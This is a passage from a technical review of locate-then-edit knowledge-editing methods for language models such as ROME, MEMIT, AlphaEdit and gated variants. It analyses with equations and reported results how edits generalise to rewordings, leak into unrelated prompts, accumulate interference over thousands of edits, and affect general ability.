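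Duan and colleagues then found that the first edit in a series scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. In GPT-J, the cosine between two keys for the same subject was close to 1, and MEMIT's success on the first fact was much lower for such pairs. Two keys for the same subject are identical only if the text before the name is also identical. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" puts the relation before the name, so the key at the end of the name can carry some information about the relation.

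### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

A "not" after the subject can't change the subject's key either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, with prompts of this kind in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. In one example, the edit sets Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English, and the test prompt is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". An edited model should not continue with "English". They also edited with the negated sentence and tested with the plain one.

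The table gives the share of prompts on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the edited answer exactly, after 2,000 edits. Each range covers the nine methods.

| Test set | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 75.6–86.4% |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 81.9–91.9% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 67.3–81.8% |
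| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 34.2–55.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every test set, and that edits work by semantically empty shortcuts. The model's causal structure offers a simpler explanation for much of this. A "not" that comes after the subject cannot change the vector the edited layer adds at the subject, and the search for that vector only rewarded giving the new answer, never withholding it. Some of the effect may not come from editing, because language models often handle negation poorly. The natural baseline is how often an unedited model completes a negated prompt with the same answer it gives without the negation.

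Results on Wiki-Counterfact also contradict the claim of a general collapse. Edited models gave the edited answer to 65–78% of plain prompts but only 4–8% of negated ones. The "not" still comes after the name, so later layers must sometimes be able to use it.

The results of the true-or-false test are harder to explain by the key. In this test, the model judges a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", so the right response is "true" rather than the word that the edit promotes. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT succeeded on 93.4% of plain CounterFact prompts, but the model accepted only 37.3% of the statements as true. On ZsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. Because "true" is always the right answer, a model's general bias towards either answer affects the scores. Even so, the gap suggests that many edits raise the probability of a word without changing how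 the model judges the fact.

But edits are not always this shallow. Ye and colleagues used an ordinary chat format to ask edited chat models questions that combine the edited fact with another fact. Another model rated the answers for consistency with the edit. On three models, the ratings averaged 55 to 66 out of 100 after ROME edits, compared with 3 to 6 without editing. On Qwen3.5-9B, 57% of the answers received full marks and 24% received none. In 81% of the correct answers, the model first stated the edited fact and then reasoned from it. Once the model has written the new answer, it can use that text in later steps, so the edit has to work only once.

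### Two requirements for the key

When the wording changes the subject's key, the strength of the edit changes too. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan et al.) derives two requirements from this. The whitened similarity to k* must be at least a minimum for keys from equivalent prompts and below a maximum for keys from unrelated prompts.

The minimum is the condition from the previous section, s(q)g > ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the old answer's lead before the edit and the new answer's lead after it, and g is the most that the full residual can shift their relative scores. For an unrelated prompt with key o, suppose that the right answer leads the edited one by ε₃, and that the full residual would reduce this lead by g′. The right answer stays ahead if

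s(o) g′ < ε₃.

With ε₁ = 3, ε₂ = 2.3 and g = 10.6 as before, and with g′ = 10.6 and ε₃ = 4, a rewording needs a strength above 0.5, and an unrelated prompt must stay below about 0.38. A longer residual lowers both limits by the same factor, so only a different key or a value pointing in a different direction can improve the separation.

The published version of the second inequality has the wrong sign, since it limits how far the edit may raise the right answer above the new one. This error doesn't affect the final bounds, which use absolute values. The minimum assumes that the new value points in the best possible direction, and the maximum assumes the worst. A rewording can therefore fail even if its key exceeds the minimum, and an unrelated answer can remain unchanged even if its key exceeds the maximum.

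Both requirements rest on the simplified model described earlier, in which a single attention layer carries the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt. Yan and colleagues treat the attention weight as fixed, but an edit can change it because attention calculates its weights from the vectors that the edit alters. They also leave out the unedited matrix's response to the changed key. In Llama-2 7B they edit layer 5 of 32, so more than twenty further layers process the result. They argue that the direct path deserves study because it is the most immediate. The inequalities are therefore a reasonable guide to what matters, but they are not enough to calculate whether a particular prompt will work.

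### A limit on every linear edit

Some combinations of requirements are impossible whatever the later layers do. Suppose that the key of a rewording is a weighted sum of preserved keys, q = Σ cᵢkᵢ. Because the update is linear, its effect at q is the same weighted sum of its effects at the preserved keys:

ΔWq = Σ cᵢ ΔWkᵢ.

Whatever its formula or rank, an edit that changes the output at each preserved key by at most a fraction η of the residual's length changes the output at q by at most η Σ|cᵢ| times that length. If η = 0.05 and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2, the output for the rewording changes by at most 10% of the residual's length.

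A second version uses the total disturbance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖ΔWq‖² ≤ (Σ cᵢ²) · ‖ΔWK‖².

When there are more keys than dimensions, many sets of coefficients produce the same q. The smallest possible Σ cᵢ² is qᵀC⁻¹q. ROME's total disturbance is ‖r‖²/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), so its retrieval strength satisfies

s(q)² ≤ (qᵀC⁻¹q) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

An unusual edited key k* makes the denominator, k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, large. This keeps ROME's disturbance small, but it also prevents a rewording with an ordinary key q from receiving much of the edit. If k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 16 times as large as qᵀC⁻¹q, the rewording receives at most a quarter of the edit. This could happen when an editor uses a rare name and a user describes the same thing in common words.

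The limit allows the edit but sets a minimum total disturbance at the preserved keys. For a typical key in GPT-2 XL, qᵀC⁻¹q is 0.064. Any update that delivers half of the residual r there must cause a total squared disturbance of at least (0.25/0.064)‖r‖² ≈ 3.9‖r‖². If this is spread evenly over 100,000 preserved keys, the change at each is only 0.6% of the residual's length. Delivering the edit and protecting the preserved keys become incompatible only when the editor allows almost no change at any preserved key.

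### Guo's locality–generalisation theorem

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, claims a stronger result: that an edit to a language model can't be perfectly local and perfectly general at once. The theorem concerns n features with keys wᵢ in d dimensions, where α = n/d is greater than 1. No two keys overlap by more than c/√d, for some constant c. Any edit that changes the output at one key by exactly r must then, according to the theorem, change the outputs at the other keys by an average of at least

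(c/√d) · ‖r‖ · (1 − 1/α).

In the theorem, "generalisation" means exact insertion at one key. The theorem doesn't cover rewordings, so even a correct proof would show a conflict between success and locality, not between generality and locality.

The proof's first step also reverses its main assumption, treating overlaps as at least c/√d when they are assumed to be at most c/√d. The keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) give a counterexample. They meet the assumptions with d = 3, α = 4/3 and c = 1.22. The update rw₁ᵀ changes the output at the first key by r and leaves the other three outputs unchanged, but the theorem requires an average change of about 0.18‖r‖.

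Later in the proof, Guo concludes that perfect locality is impossible because it imposes n − 1 conditions on d − 1 free directions. But a system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution if the equations are consistent, as they are in the example. Guo then assumes that the best compromise satisfies some conditions completely and does not reduce the error in the rest, whereas least squares generally spreads the error over all of them.

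A sound version of the result follows from ROME's formula. Let t = wᵢᵀC⁻¹wᵢ, where C is the raw sum over all n keys. The smallest total squared disturbance that an exact edit at wᵢ can cause at the other keys is

‖r‖² · (1 − t)/t.

This total is zero when t = 1, that is, when wᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other keys. Over all the keys, t averages d/n = 1/α, and at that value the total is (α − 1)‖r‖². With the thesis's figures for Llama-2 7B, d = 4,096 and α = 2.1, the root-mean-square change across the other keys is 1.1% of the residual's length, close to the 0.9% from the published formula. So the theorem is roughly right for a typical key but does not hold for every key, and the unavoidable damage from one edit is small.

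Guo derives from the theorem an "editing budget" of about 13 edits for Llama-2 7B, after which the model should be retrained. This calculation adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way, although the derivation treats the edits as independent. The total of independent disturbances grows with the square root of the number of edits, which gives a budget of about 85 from the same figures. The calculation also uses d = 4,096, the width of the model's running vectors, but the keys that ROME uses have 11,008 entries. With that width and the same number of features, α would be 0.78, a value the theorem does not cover.

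Guo found that ROME damages Llama-2 7B quickly. The edited model retained 90.8% of 5,000 known facts after 10 edits and 58.1% after 50. These results match the predicted budget, but they only weakly support the formula because Guo chose its tolerance to correspond to measurable damage on these same facts.

### How far rewordings move the key

Yan and colleagues measured how wording affects the key in Llama-2 7B, using 100 CounterFact records. For each subject, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the name ten times, and they shuffled the name's tokens into ten random orders. They also put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in front of the prompt. They divided each whitened similarity by the subject's similarity to itself to get a retrieval strength.

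Rephrased and shuffled names generally had strengths below 0.4, and some were no higher than random keys. Adding unrelated text before the prompt lowered strengths less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

They then tested single edits on 400 other records. In this table, an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Rephrased subject | Shuffled subject | Long unrelated context |
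|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 100.0% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 13.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 30.0% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 99.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 99.6% | 69.4% | 63.2% | 20.0% | 94.1% |

The last three columns are in the order the measured strengths predict. But a strength below 0.4 is evidently enough for many edits, since 61% of the rephrased subjects still produced the new answer. A long residual would explain this, and Yan and colleagues found that ROME's new values were much longer than the ones they replaced.

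The shuffled names are useful for probing the key, but they are a doubtful test of an edit because a name such as "ia Sloven" doesn't clearly refer to Slovenia. If the model doesn't give the new answer for such a name, its output isn't necessarily wrong.

Changes in the key also can't explain all the failures on reworded prompts, since CounterFact's rewordings keep the subject's exact name. With ROME on Llama-2 7B, putting 512 tokens of unrelated text in front of the prompt lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points, while rewording the prompt lowered it by 36. Much of the loss from rewording probably arises after the edited layer, in how the model combines the new value with different words, so better keys would do little to reduce it.

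### Unrelated text with similar keys

Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for unrelated text that might trigger an edit. They looked for keys with high whitened similarity to CounterFact subjects and left out passages that mentioned the subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and the closest match for the BMW Z3 ended in "The Toyota Celica". Many of the ten closest matches for each subject had similarity scores above 2,500.

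They conclude that an edit to these subjects would inevitably affect the matching passages. This is strictly true, because any nonzero similarity applies some of the edit. But the scores aren't divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, the subject's similarity to itself, so they don't measure how much. A score of 3,900 would mean a strength of 0.98 if that similarity were 4,000, and 0.1 if it were 39,000. Only a test of edited models on these passages could show whether the model's answer changes.

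These matches don't contradict the Covariance Trap study, which found average cosines of only 0.04 and 0.11 between the keys of different subjects. The closest match among 80 million can be far closer than the average, and the two measurements use different scales, since a cosine ignores C. The closest matches come from related meanings, such as two basketball players, two cars, or the "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16", whose keys had a cosine of about 0.5 in the Covariance Trap study. For random directions in the 11,008 dimensions of Llama-2 7B's keys, the largest of 80 million cosines would be only about 0.06, so chance alone doesn't explain the close matches.

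Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, identified where much of this leakage comes from. They collected keys for 10,000 entities and found the directions that account for the largest part of the keys' total squared length (40% in Llama 3). They then measured how much of an edit's effect came through those directions. With MEMIT, it was 28% on the edited prompts but 68% on CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. With AlphaEdit, it was 46% and 81%. They call these directions "entity-agnostic", which is too strong, because the keys of CounterFact subjects still have 28% of their variance there. But keys can share a set of such directions and remain nearly orthogonal on average, as long as different topics use different directions within it.

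This suggests a repair that keeps the edit linear. SUIT removes the edited key's component along the shared directions before calculating the update, and also restricts the search for the new value. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3, made in batches of 100, SUIT had 74.2% locality and 90.3% generality, compared with 31.0% and 88.7% for AlphaEdit. Removing more of the shared component raised locality further, but removing too much weakened the edits.

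### Learned keys

REP (Robust Edit Pathway), the repair that Yan and colleagues propose, changes the keys instead of the edit. It puts a small trained network, or adapter, in front of the edited matrix. For each key k, the adapter calculates a correction and a gate value. If the gate value is below 0.9, the adapter leaves k unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies the correction by the gate value and adds the result to k. Training moves the keys of rephrased and shuffled names towards k*, as measured by whitened similarity, while keeping k* in place.

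The table shows ROME's success on Llama-2 7B with and without REP. The adapter's training data included only some of the alternative names and contexts, and none of the new answers.

| Test | ROME | ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased subject, seen in training | 61.0% | 88.0% |
| Rephrased subject, new | 62.6% | 75.5% |
| Shuffled subject, seen in training | 13.0% | 59.9% |
| Shuffled subject, new | 13.7% | 28.7% |
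| Long context, seen in training | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Long context, new | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| Reworded prompt | 63.8% | 66.9% |
| Locality | 96.1% | 94.6% |

The headline gain of 66.4 percentage points was measured with EMMET as the editor, on shuffled names that the adapter had seen. About half of the gain on rephrased names carries over to names it had not seen. REP adds only 3 points on reworded prompts, which fits the view that most failures on those prompts arise after the key is computed.

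With ROME, REP also reduced locality only slightly on Mistral-7B, from 94.1% to 92.8%. Locality fell further on Qwen2-7B, from 95.6% to 91.0% with ROME, from 90.3% to 81.8% with MEMIT, and from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET. This is probably because REP's training objective only pulls equivalent keys together and has no term that pushes unrelated keys away.

REP's gate controls only the adapter. When the gate is closed, an unrelated key reaches the edited matrix unchanged and still receives s(q)r. REP can therefore make an edit apply to more rewordings, but it can't remove any of the leakage the linear edit already causes.

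### Gates on the edit itself

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, put the gate on the edit. Their layer returns

Wk + Σ gᵢ(k)uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the change for edit i and gᵢ(k) is a gate value between 0 and 1. To calculate the gate, the layer scales the key to length 1, takes its inner product with a learned vector and compares the result with a threshold. Far enough below the threshold, the gate is exactly zero.

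ALOE learns where each edit applies from the full request instead of the subject alone, so the relation can influence the gate. Its training examples include questions about other facts with the same subject. This addresses the same-subject problem. In a test with 632 edits, keys from the full request gave all 632 distinct addresses, while keys that ignored the subject gave only 179.

Across three models and three test sets, with 839 to 1,301 edits each, ALOE's success was between 95.5% and 99.9% and its locality between 98.1% and 100%, but its generality was only 21.7% to 47.2%. AlphaEdit had the opposite pattern on Llama-3.1-8B, with 81.3% generality and 32.5% locality on CounterFact.

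ALOE misses rewordings because its gates stay nearly closed for them. On 256 CounterFact cases, the average gate value was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rewordings. Li and colleagues set each threshold so that the most similar out-of-scope example stays below it, which favours locality. Without this step, locality fell by 96.5 points, while generality rose slightly. The conflict between locality and generality remains, but the gate makes the compromise explicit and lets the editor adjust it.

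A gate like this loses the guarantees that depend on linearity. The edit's strength is no longer a fixed linear function of the key, so the strength at a sum of two keys is no longer the sum of their strengths. Averaging the edited key over several random texts no longer ensures that the strengths for those texts average 1. ROME's proof of minimal disturbance doesn't apply either, because it compares only linear updates.

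In return, a gated edit can have exactly no effect across a whole region of key space, whereas a rank-one linear edit has no effect only on a hyperplane, where real keys almost never lie. If every gate in the edited layer stays closed at every token of a prompt, the edit changes neither the layer's outputs nor the model's answer.

A gated edit can also change the output for a rewording whose key is a linear combination of preserved keys, which a linear edit cannot do without changing a preserved output. Suppose that the preserved keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and that a rewording has the key (1, 1). A linear edit that leaves both preserved outputs unchanged must also leave the output at (1, 1) unchanged, because (1, 1) is the sum of the preserved keys. Now suppose that a gate rescales each key to length 1, takes its dot product with (0.71, 0.71), and opens if the result is above 0.8. The result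 is about 0.71 for each preserved key and 1 for the rewording, so the gate opens only for the rewording.

If several keys open a gate of this form with a positive threshold, every weighted average of them with positive weights also opens it. A more flexible gate could exclude such an average, but no theorem guarantees that training will find the right boundary.

### Testing whether an edit should apply

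Several older methods, beginning with SERAC, keep the edits outside the model and use a scope classifier to decide whether a stored edit applies to a query. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) examined whether the usual test sets can measure how well such a classifier works. Singh built INLAY, which stores edits in an external table and leaves the model frozen. For each of 1,689 queries from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE, Singh tried every available action: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved evidence, or ignoring the edits.

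A perfect classifier, which picked an action that worked whenever there was one, answered 78.74% of the queries correctly. A fixed rule of reciting the stored answer whenever possible, and otherwise reasoning from the evidence, scored the same. Ignoring the edits was never the only right choice, because every query asked about an edited fact. When Singh deleted the relevant edit from the table for half of the queries, the perfect classifier scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule.

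CounterFact's locality prompts do test the scope decision, since a classifier that always applies an edit would do badly on them. Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks can't measure this decision at all is therefore too strong. It holds for the success and rewording questions, where a gate loses no points for opening too often. The locality prompts are still easy in one respect, because they name subjects other than the edited one.

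RippleEdits, a test set that includes other facts about the edited subject, is harder. GPT-J got 17.0% of these facts right before editing, 6.3% after editing with ROME, 8.2% with AlphaEdit and 5.1% with INLAY. INLAY guarantees unchanged output when no edit applies, but that didn't help here because its gate opened for questions about relations that hadn't been edited. In a separate test, adding a check on the relation reduced the rate of these mistakes from 97% to 67%. When Singh turned the check on for RippleEdits, the overall score on GPT-J rose only from 22.5% to 22.8%.

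## Many edits in one matrix

Each new edit adds an update to a matrix that already contains the earlier updates. Every linear edit also affects keys other than its own, so a new edit can change what the matrix returns for previously edited keys. An edit that works at first may therefore fail after a few hundred more.

### How a later edit disturbs an earlier one

Suppose ROME makes n edits in turn, with keys k₁ to kₙ and the same C throughout. Let Wᵢ₋₁ be the matrix before edit i, and let rᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ be the residual. Edit i adds sᵢ(q)rᵢ to the matrix's output for every key q, where the retrieval strength sᵢ(q) is the whitened similarity of q to kᵢ divided by the whitened similarity of kᵢ to itself.

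Right after edit j, the matrix returns vⱼ at kⱼ. After all n edits, it returns

Wₙkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ sᵢ(kⱼ) rᵢ, summed over i from j + 1 to n.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) derives this sum and calls it the interference term. It is the same crosstalk as before, with whitened similarity in place of plain overlap. Every later edit interferes with the first one, and none interferes with the last. For an unedited key, the sum includes all n edits.

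Interference between two edits is not symmetric. Suppose the edited keys are k₁ = (10, 1) and k₂ = (0, 2) in the earlier two-dimensional example, where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Their whitened similarity to each other is 2, while k₁ has a similarity of 2 with itself and k₂ has 4. If the edit at k₂ comes second, it adds half of its residual to the output at k₁. If the edit at k₁ comes second, it adds its entire residual to the output at k₂, moving that output far from the value just stored.

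Small overlaps matter once there are enough edits. Suppose each later edit reaches kⱼ with a strength of 0.1, and the residuals are equally long. If the residuals point in unrelated directions, the squared lengths of their contributions add up, and the interference is as long as one residual after 100 edits. If they all point the same way, it reaches that length after ten edits. Hu and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which corresponds to this worst case.

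They also argue that editing without loss is possible only if the whitened keys are orthogonal, and that overlap is therefore the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. This claim is too strong for the edited facts. In the example, k₁ and k₂ are linearly independent, so some matrix returns both new values exactly. ROME doesn't find this matrix because it calculates each update as if there were no other edits. Overlap among the preserved keys, however, is unavoidable once they outnumber the dimensions.

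### Overlaps measured in eleven models

Some overlap is therefore certain. Hu and colleagues measured its size by calculating the retrieval strength between every pair of keys for 128 CounterFact subjects, at every layer of eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B. They found nonzero overlaps everywhere. Most were close to zero, but a few were very large.

Hu and colleagues summarized each distribution by its kurtosis, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. They took this to mean that overlaps are weaker in larger models. But kurtosis stays the same if every overlap doubles, so a high value doesn't mean the overlaps are small. The mean squared strength of the overlaps would be a better measure because it determines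 how fast interference accumulates.

The most striking pairs come from the first layer, where "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a strength above 0.95 in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and in GPT-J. An edit that made French the native language of one would therefore do the same for the other. In GPT-J the strength was 1.00, as it was for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that such subjects are closely related in meaning. A simpler explanation is that they share a last token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token, and any two subjects that end in the same token have identical keys there. Both operating system names end in "1", and both surnames probably end in "ovsky". Editors work in later layers, where the key also depends on the rest of the name, so these pairs reveal little about real edits.

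### Reproducing the batch solution one edit at a time

An editor who has all the facts at once can avoid much of this interference by solving for the edits jointly, as MEMIT does. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu et al.) shows how to reach the same matrix when the facts arrive one at a time.

Let W₀ be the original matrix and uᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ the residual measured from it. MEMIT's solution for the first t edits together is W₀ + Δₜ, where

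Δₜ = BₜAₜ⁻¹, with Aₜ = C₀ + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and Bₜ = Σ uᵢkᵢᵀ.

As before, C₀ is the weighted covariance of ordinary keys. Now a new edit arrives with key k, value v and residual u. It adds kkᵀ to A and ukᵀ to B, so

Δₜ₊₁Aₜ₊₁ = ΔₜAₜ + ukᵀ = Δₜ(Aₜ₊₁ − kkᵀ) + ukᵀ.

Multiplying on the right by the inverse of Aₜ₊₁ gives the update:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + (u − Δₜk) kᵀAₜ₊₁⁻¹.

The bracket equals v − Wₜk, the current matrix's error at the new key. The inverse depends on all the earlier edited keys, so the correction gives less weight to directions they use. The editor stores only A and the weights, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of edits. Statisticians call this method recursive least squares.

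Liu and colleagues compare this update with two others. A history-agnostic editor repeats the single-edit formula and leaves the earlier keys out of A. A history-regularized editor includes those keys but adds r kᵀAₜ₊₁⁻¹ without first subtracting Δₜk from r.

The second method differs from the batch-equivalent one if r is the residual from the original matrix, because the editor then adds again what earlier edits have already contributed at k. If r is instead the residual from the current matrix, as in AlphaEdit's published objective, the two updates are identical for the same keys and values. Any gap between them in experiments may then come from the keys and values themselves, which the batch-equivalent editor computes with the original model and AlphaEdit normally computes with the model as edited so far.

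### Bounds on the weights

Liu and colleagues then bound how far each method can enlarge the matrix. Their measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Suppose that no residual is longer than ℓ and no key longer than m, and let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of C₀. Suppose also that the average of kkᵀ over the edited keys has no eigenvalue below a positive number a. After t edits, the norm exceeds that of W₀ by at most the following amounts:

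| Method | Bound on the increase |
|---|---|
| History-agnostic | ℓt / (2√λ_min) |
| History-regularized | (ℓm/a)(1 + ln t) |
| Batch-equivalent | ℓm/a |

The linear bound comes from adding t updates, each of limited size. When A includes the earlier keys, step i contributes at most ℓm/(ia). The sum of 1/i up to t is at most 1 + ln t, so the total is at most (ℓm/a)(1 + ln t). The batch solution divides the sum of t terms by a matrix that also grows in proportion to t, so t cancels.

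These are upper limits, and actual growth may be much slower. They also depend on keys and residuals staying bounded, which an unstable editor does not ensure. Liu and colleagues explain that some norms explode near collapse because ℓ and m can grow with the weights. The limits are more reliable for the batch-equivalent editor, which takes its keys and residuals from the original model.

The condition on a is more of a problem. An average of t outer products has rank at most t, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero until there are at least as many edits as entries in a key. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 entries per key and Qwen3-8B has 12,288. The constant bound therefore can't apply to either model at any point in a series of 10,000 edits. Without that condition, C₀ alone still gives a bound for the batch solution, by the same argument as in the history-agnostic case:

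‖Δₜ‖ ≤ ℓ√t / (2√λ_min).

This grows with the square root of the number of edits, which is slower than linear but not constant.

### Ten thousand edits to Qwen3-8B

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time in layers 4 to 8 of Qwen3-8B, using the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT. They also tracked general ability on benchmarks including SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive from negative sentiment, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

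| Edits | Success | Generality | Locality | SST-2 | MMLU | Weight norm, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 84.0% | 72.5% | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 81.5% | 70.5% | 212 |

General ability hardly changed. In the same series of experiments, history-agnostic editors typically failed within a few hundred edits, and the history-regularized MEMIT failed at around 6,000. Methods that shrink or project each update after calculating it delayed a history-agnostic editor's failure by only a few hundred edits.

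The weights remained stable, but their norms grew between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, by 25% in layer 4 and by 4% to 12% in the other four layers. The growth in layer 4 fits the square-root bound better than the constant one, although it slowed towards the end.

The locality score of 8.8% evidently measures how often the edited model's top choice matches the dataset's answer. The model often doesn't rank that answer first even without editing, so the score doesn't mean that the edits changed 91% of unrelated answers. Liu and colleagues describe locality as preserving the model's original output, and their formula counts how often the edited model's top choice is the "original" answer. If that answer were the unedited model's own, a method that left the model untouched would score 100%. But in their tests on Llama 3 8B, SERAC, which keeps its edits outside the weights and had a success rate of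 zero, scored 21.6%.

Locality in this test is therefore closer to accuracy on neighbouring facts, so one has to compare it with the unedited model's score. On Llama 3 8B, the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, almost the same as SERAC. Liu and colleagues give no unedited score for Qwen3-8B. The fall from 11.3% to 8.8% means the model lost about a fifth of the answers it still got right after 1,000 edits. These scores are not comparable with the CounterFact locality scores of 60% to 80% in earlier sections, because there the old answer only had to be more probable than the new one.

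Generality, the share of rewordings that produce the new answer, was only 54.4% after 1,000 edits, even though almost every edit worked on its own prompt. The next 9,000 edits lowered it by just 5.4 points, so most of the failures on rewordings can't come from accumulated interference. On ZsRE, the same method still had 84.5% generality after 10,000 edits, with nearly the same weight norms.

A bound on the weights limits how much the matrix can change in total. Even an unedited model satisfies this limit, so the bound doesn't ensure that a reworded prompt retrieves the edit, or that later layers turn the retrieved value into the right answer.

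### Rounding errors and several layers

The equivalence with batch editing is exact in algebra, but rounding errors alone can lower the success rate by ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of carrying out the update in 32-bit arithmetic on Qwen3-8B, measuring success after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The fastest method, which updates both the inverse of A and the weights step by step, reached 81.2%. Recalculating the inverse each time raised this to 88.2%. Accumulating A and B and calculating the weights afresh from W₀ gave 91.3%, the same as batch editing.

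The proof also requires every key and residual to stay fixed. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues ensured this by giving each layer its own objective, computed with the original model. The sequential editor then produces the same weights as the batch editor, but those weights may not retrieve the edits exactly as planned. Once layer 4 has changed, the prompt produces a different key at layer 5 from the one the editor used.

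MEMIT spreads an edit across layers and recomputes the keys and residuals after each one, which breaks the equivalence between sequential and batch editing. In a series of edits, each new change to layer 4 alters the keys of old edits at layer 5 and above, so the stored A and B for those layers become outdated. A batch editor would compute them all after the final change to layer 4.

Liu and colleagues tested how much harm this does, again with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. They computed the target values either with the original model or with the model as edited so far.

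| Method | CounterFact success | CounterFact generality | ZsRE success | ZsRE generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch MEMIT | 92.1% | 50.1% | 91.3% | 85.9% |
| Sequential, values from the original model | 89.7% | 48.2% | 88.8% | 83.7% |
| Sequential, values from the edited model | 93.8% | 48.1% | 98.3% | 89.9% |

The last method does better than batch editing on three of the four measures. The batch solution is optimal only for fixed keys and values in a single matrix, so an editor that uses a different solution can still produce a better model.

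### The argument from low-variance directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, they argue that editing weights damages a model because of the shape of its internal representations.

They collect a layer's output vectors for many texts and find the principal directions, along which these outputs vary independently. Along direction k, the outputs typically have size σₖ/√n, where σₖ is the singular value and n the number of texts. If an edit changes the output by cₖ along that direction, the change relative to the normal size is

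Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ.

For a given change, Rₖ is larger along directions where σₖ is smaller. A change that would be negligible where σₖ is large can therefore far exceed anything the model normally produces where σₖ is small. Ren and colleagues argue that this distorts the input to later layers, and that repeated edits make the distortion worse. If the changes along a direction always have the same sign, Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

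The analysis assumes that the singular values are very uneven, that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the principal directions stay fixed as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues present the last assumption as an idealization, since the quiet directions drifted quickly in their measurements. The edits considered here do not need the linear approximation. It is meant for cases where a nonlinear function follows the edited matrix, but in most models no such function follows the down-projection, and an edit changes the down-projection's output by exactly ΔWk.

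The argument is weakest where it infers a worse model from a large Rₖ. The theorem only restates that dividing by a small number gives a large one. The effect of a change along a quiet direction depends on how strongly later layers respond to it, and they may hardly respond at all. Ren and colleagues accept that a large Rₖ doesn't by itself imply failure, and offer correlations as further evidence. For ROME and MEMIT, most performance measures fell as Rₖ rose over a series of edits. But Rₖ and performance would both change with the number of edits even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, most correlations were weak, and the only significant ones linked a larger Rₖ with better generality.

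The measurements of Rₖ are also doubtful. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit reportedly gave an Rₖ above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions at several layers. The average at layer 5 was 339, but almost all of this came from one direction with an Rₖ of 1.38 million. That direction's singular value is about 57 million times smaller than the largest, a difference that exceeds the precision of 32-bit numbers, so it may be just rounding error.

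The sizes of the changes look wrong as well. All three editors changed the output of layer 30 by an average of 9.00, with the same spread and maximum, although their updates differ. At layer 31, which receives the output of layer 30, the average change was only 0.03 to 0.53. An edit to an early layer could hardly produce this pattern, but a mismatch between the inputs compared before and after editing could. The argument about quiet directions may still be right, but these figures don't support it.

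### Lost abilities and a retrieval baseline

The tests of the edited models don't depend on this theory. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, and gave it five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 53.5% before editing. With ROME, it was 50.7% after 10 edits and zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, it was still 53.1% after 100 edits. On three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average again fell to zero with ROME, but only from 54.2% to 52.9% with AlphaEdit.

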